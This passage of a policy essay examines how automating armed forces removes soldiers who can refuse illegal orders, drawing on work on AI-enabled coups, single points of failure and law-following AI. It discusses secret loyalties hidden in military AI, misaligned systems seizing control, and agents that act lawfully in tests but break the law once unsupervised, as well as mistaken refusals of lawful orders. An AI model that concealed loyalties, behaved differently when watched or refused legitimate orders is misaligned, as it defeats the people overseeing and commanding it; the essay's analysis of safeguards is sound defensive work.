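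France also fights alongside allies, and under the same guideline it should preserve interoperability with them "to the fullest extent possible". In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the American targeting software, for its operations command. French officers who serve there will use Palantir's product however good AMIAD's becomes. Common data formats would let a French system exchange target files with Maven while France kept its own model and training data. But French commanders would still depend on the allied system for intelligence that only their allies had collected. If the American supplier or government cut off access during a joint operation, the commanders would lose that intelligence, though French weapons would keep working.

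## Armed forces without soldiers who can refuse an order

An army that owns its weapons and their software no longer has to worry that a company will switch them off, but its own commanders may still misuse them. A president can give a genuine order to arrest the opposition or fire on a crowd, and that order can pass down an unbroken chain of command to weapons that stay within their limits. Until now, such orders have needed soldiers to carry them out, and some of those soldiers might refuse.

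### The duty to refuse

French soldiers have a duty to obey, but the rules of discipline summarised in the Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion forbid superiors to give orders that break French or international law, and forbid subordinates to carry them out. Both may be liable if they do. The Defence Code describes the acts a subordinate must not carry out as "manifestly illegal" or contrary to the law of armed conflict. A gunner therefore doesn't have to judge whether a war has a legal basis, but he must refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

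American military law punishes soldiers for disobeying lawful orders, and courts-martial presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. But a soldier can't use obedience as a defence if he knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, said he had followed orders, and a court-martial convicted him of murder.

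Subordinates' legal liability matters most when the person giving the orders is immune from prosecution. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents immunity from prosecution for some official acts, and the dissenting judges feared that this would cover an order to assassinate a rival. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that such an order would still be unlawful. The officers who received it could be prosecuted for obeying, so they would have good reason to refuse, though a president might promise them pardons.

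Leaders don't always welcome reminders of this duty. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly and five other members of Congress told American troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious behaviour, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into Kelly, a retired navy captain.

### What refusal has and hasn't prevented

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to lift it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command later testified that his commander had ordered him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. Cho told his men to wait and reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. Yoon denied ordering their removal. When the Constitutional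 Court removed him from office in April 2025, it found that the lawmakers had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

Few of those soldiers openly refused orders, and some flew to the parliament by helicopter and broke its windows. Much of the protection came from people acting slowly, which obedient software would not do.

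O'Keefe and colleagues explain that an aspiring dictator needs the army, the police and the bureaucracy to carry out a coup, and people in each of them may decide not to go along. Ordinary workers can also make a coup less profitable by refusing to cooperate with the new regime.

Refusal is much less dependable when soldiers face defenceless people. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) studies a German police battalion of just under 500 men that received orders in July 1942 to kill the Jews of Józefów in occupied Poland. The commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward at once. Others dropped out later, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those assigned to shoot continued until about 1,500 people were dead.

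An army can also replace someone who refuses. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against demonstrators. The army jailed him, and his troops went in under other officers and killed civilians. In Seoul there was no time to replace Cho before the vote. Refusal seems to work best when plotters need many people's help within a few hours. Automated forces would therefore probably weaken the protection against coups more than the protection against massacres, which is already poor. A machine without fear or hatred might commit fewer atrocities without orders, but it would not resist one that its commander wanted.

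### A single point of failure

Stefan Torges's *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes an army as a network that breaks large orders into small ones. "Take and hold this island", for example, becomes thousands of instructions to steer a ship or engage a target. People at each level normally obey, but in rare cases they can question, delay or refuse an order, so a corrupt order at one level doesn't automatically spread to every level below.

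Torges fears that automation will remove the people who can refuse an order, level by level. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" programme, one pilot directs several drones. If a pilot and three drones replace four piloted aircraft, the number of people in the air who could refuse falls from four to one. Later, a lead drone might receive an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and divide the work among a swarm without human direction. In the extreme case, if software also replaces the headquarters above, one person could command the whole force.

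Suppose a president needs 20 companies to seize the capital, and each captain has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If the captains decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If copies of one program run all the companies, they will probably all respond the same way. In that case, if the program also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is 90 per cent. Real captains watch one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent. But they have different consciences, careers and families, and a president can't be sure of all of them in advance.

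A hacker could exploit such concentrated control, as could a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Both would be acting outside the chain of command. Torges's remaining case is an insider who uses the authority they already hold to stage a coup.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines that danger and identifies three risks. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, somebody could hide a secret loyalty in a system that others trust, or a small group could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Davidson discusses the paper in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Torges's argument mostly concerns the first risk. A secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because a president who thought the army was obeying him could discover during a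 crisis that it obeyed someone else.

No country's armed forces are close to Torges's extreme case. Drones still need people to repair, refuel and arm them, and those people can refuse too. But a strike by mechanics takes days to have an effect, and drones that are already armed could seize a parliament in an hour. The danger also begins well before all soldiers have been replaced. If 20 people with good software can do the targeting work of 2,000, only those 20 can object to a target.

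### Safeguards that commanders want, and one they don't

Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command, which also puts enormous force in a few people's hands. Integrity of command ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders, for example by having each weapon check a cryptographic signature. Containment limits how much of the force anyone can reach through one compromised headquarters and avoids weaknesses shared by every weapon. Soundness of command checks the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting those lower in the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

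| Safeguard | Against a hacker who takes over one headquarters | Against a president who orders a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Makes forged orders much harder to send | No help, because the order is genuine |
| Containment | Limits the attack to that headquarters' weapons | Little help if the president commands every headquarters |
| Soundness of command | Helps if the attack also needs a second approval | Can stop the order |

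Commanders have strong reasons to want the first two, which help keep hackers from taking control of their forces. Soundness protects other people from the commander, so Torges expects commanders to resist it, and it usually requires their agreement. He may be too optimistic about containment. By his own account, armies automate partly to act faster and more coherently, and ten swarms that can't take orders from the same headquarters are harder to coordinate than one. A commander under pressure from an enemy could well decide to connect them.

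Davidson et al. propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should buy these systems from several suppliers to make a shared flaw or secret loyalty less likely. The limit on what one person may direct is easy to apply to a general, who can be given fewer drones, but much harder to apply to a president or cabinet with constitutional power over all the armed forces. Limiting which forces they direct would mean that some of the army did not answer to the government, which the French principle of liberty of action rules out. A limit at the top therefore has to apply to the orders, by requiring another person's consent for some of them or by making the weapons unable to carry them out.

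### Software that won't carry out unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose the second of these. They want governments to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer as an expert would, only if developers have designed them to refuse illegal requests from the people they serve. They call this "law-following AI" and contrast it with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get the people they serve into trouble.

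Their main illustration is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. She sends the order through an AI adviser that can pass her commands directly to the forces. This channel is meant to preserve the chain of command by letting her keep control of the forces if she can't reach the secretary of defence in a crisis, but it also bypasses the people who might have refused her order.

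Fear of prison won't deter software, so O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents have to be designed to follow the law. For the most sensitive government work, they would require proof that an agent does so before anyone may use it. American law already bars people with serious criminal convictions from many positions of public trust, generally including the armed forces, and they want a similar rule for AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, make the same case more briefly.

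It is doubtful whether developers can deliver this. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal side of the proposal but questions whether anyone can durably build legal compliance into an AI system. An agent might behave lawfully in every test and then break the law once it is no longer closely supervised. Testers would also have to look for secret loyalties that someone has deliberately hidden from them.

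Dividing orders into small tasks creates another difficulty. Colonel Cho knew that he was outside a parliament and that his men were supposed to remove lawmakers. A drone ordered to block a street may have no information about who is trying to use the street, and blocking a street is usually lawful. The check therefore has to cover the whole plan, before the software divides it into tasks. Checks on individual drones remain useful for acts that are unlawful in almost any setting, such as attacking people who have surrendered, if the drone's sensors can recognise them.

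### Who decides what is unlawful

Suppose developers could make the software reliable. Someone would still have to decide which law it follows and who interprets it.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent reach its own legal conclusions, but worry that it could reach very unorthodox ones and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore the possibility that someone might bribe the judge or hide the evidence, or that the president might grant a pardon. This approach has a serious gap in military matters, because many rules that bind a government never come before a court.

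The government's lawyers could fill that gap. American presidents can adopt interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require AI agents to sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. If the agents always accepted the president's interpretation, they would not protect against a president who called a coup lawful. Yoon also claimed a constitutional basis for martial law.

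Giving the power to judges would concentrate it in another way. A single trial judge, by mistake or under pressure, might change how every AI agent in the government behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that such disputes go first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that designers would have to choose whether agents follow a law's wording or its purpose, and that most people don't want perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of.

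Weapons should probably be designed not to carry out a short, public list of clearly illegal acts, such as attacking parliament, killing detainees and firing on unarmed demonstrators. Parliament would enact the list, and inspectors outside the chain of command would test whether the weapons comply. The list would leave out many unlawful orders, but in France and the United States soldiers' duty to refuse is also strongest where the illegality is obvious.

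### When the refusal is a mistake

The risk of mistaken refusals is another reason to keep the list short. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the software refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders but also 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. In 10,000 orders it will refuse about one unlawful order and ten lawful ones, and officers would soon treat a refusal as a fault to work around. If designers limit refusals to flagrant cases, the software might catch only 70 per cent of unlawful orders but refuse just one lawful order in 100,000. Seven out of eight refusals would then be correct. These figures are invented, but because unlawful orders are rare, even a small rate of mistaken refusals can outnumber the correct ones.

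A mistaken refusal can also get people killed. If software mistakes an enemy platoon in civilian clothes for demonstrators, every drone running it may hold fire while the platoon attacks. When one soldier wrongly refuses, his superior can give the order to someone else, and a court-martial can later decide who was right.

Letting a commander override the software when it wrongly refuses an order would also let him override it when the order is criminal. Engineers could make every override require the agreement of someone outside his chain of command and leave a record he can't delete. Or they could allow no override but let the commander give the task to soldiers instead. Soldiers could carry out a lawful order, though more slowly and at greater risk, while a commander giving a criminal order would again have to find people willing to obey it. This works only while the army has enough soldiers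 to do the job, which is a reason not to automate everything even if machines fight better. Automatic guns defending a base against missiles should be programmed to refuse on very few grounds, since no soldier could take over in the seconds available.

### Is this the weapon that France rejects?

A weapon that does not carry out its orders seems like the uncontrolled machine that the Defence Ethics Committee wants to forbid. A drone that refuses to attack also appears to cancel its mission, which only the chain of command may do.

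The committee's definitions support the opposite conclusion, because a drone that refuses is applying a rule people gave it, not changing its rules. The committee says that a partially autonomous weapon can't take "lethal initiatives" that would alter its scope, and holding fire is not a lethal initiative. Command can write the refusal into the employment framework as one of the mission's constraints, just as it can order a drone in advance to turn back if the enemy jams it. The committee avoids describing machines in human terms and might prefer to call this a constraint rather than a refusal.

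The drone must do no more than refuse the order and report the refusal. If it also attacked the commander or chose a target it classified as more lawful, it would be setting its own mission, and the French objection would fully apply.

But if the constraint is acceptable only because command wrote it, command can presumably delete it before giving a criminal order. To be effective against a bad commander, the constraint has to come from someone he can't overrule, such as parliament. That shouldn't violate the government's liberty of action when an order really is unlawful, since the government has no right to have soldiers obey such an order either. The conflict arises when the software wrongly blocks a lawful order, because the government then can't use forces it is entitled to use. French judges have accepted that other constitutional requirements may limit liberty of action, so a rare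 mistake might be tolerable, but a long or vague list of forbidden acts would be much harder to defend.

### Approval by several people

A government could instead require several people to approve the most dangerous orders. This keeps the decision with humans, who can reject a plan because it is reckless or wrong even if it is legal. It also avoids the need to write the law into software. But the approvers have to be independent, because officials whom the president can dismiss at will are a weak check.

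Suppose a law requires the president, the defence chief and the speaker of parliament all to agree before armed drones operate inside the country. If each can be reached within ten minutes 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three will be available about 86 per cent of the time. Requiring only two of the three raises this to over 99 per cent, but the president and a loyal defence chief could then act without the speaker. If the law requires the speaker and either of the other two, the figure is about 95 per cent, and allowing a deputy to act for the speaker would raise it further.

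In France, giving the speaker such a veto might require a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution puts the armed forces at the government's disposal. Germany already requires the Bundestag's consent before its troops fight abroad. A rule limited to domestic operations would be easier to accept than a general one, because it would cover the orders most useful in a coup while leaving the government free to respond to a foreign attack.

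Approval by several people can't replace limits in the weapons, however, because nobody can assemble three officials for every shot. The officials might properly approve sending 500 drones to protect the capital during a riot. If the local commander then orders one to fire at people running away, the three officials won't be watching, and unless a soldier has to carry out the order, only a limit in the drone can prevent the shot.
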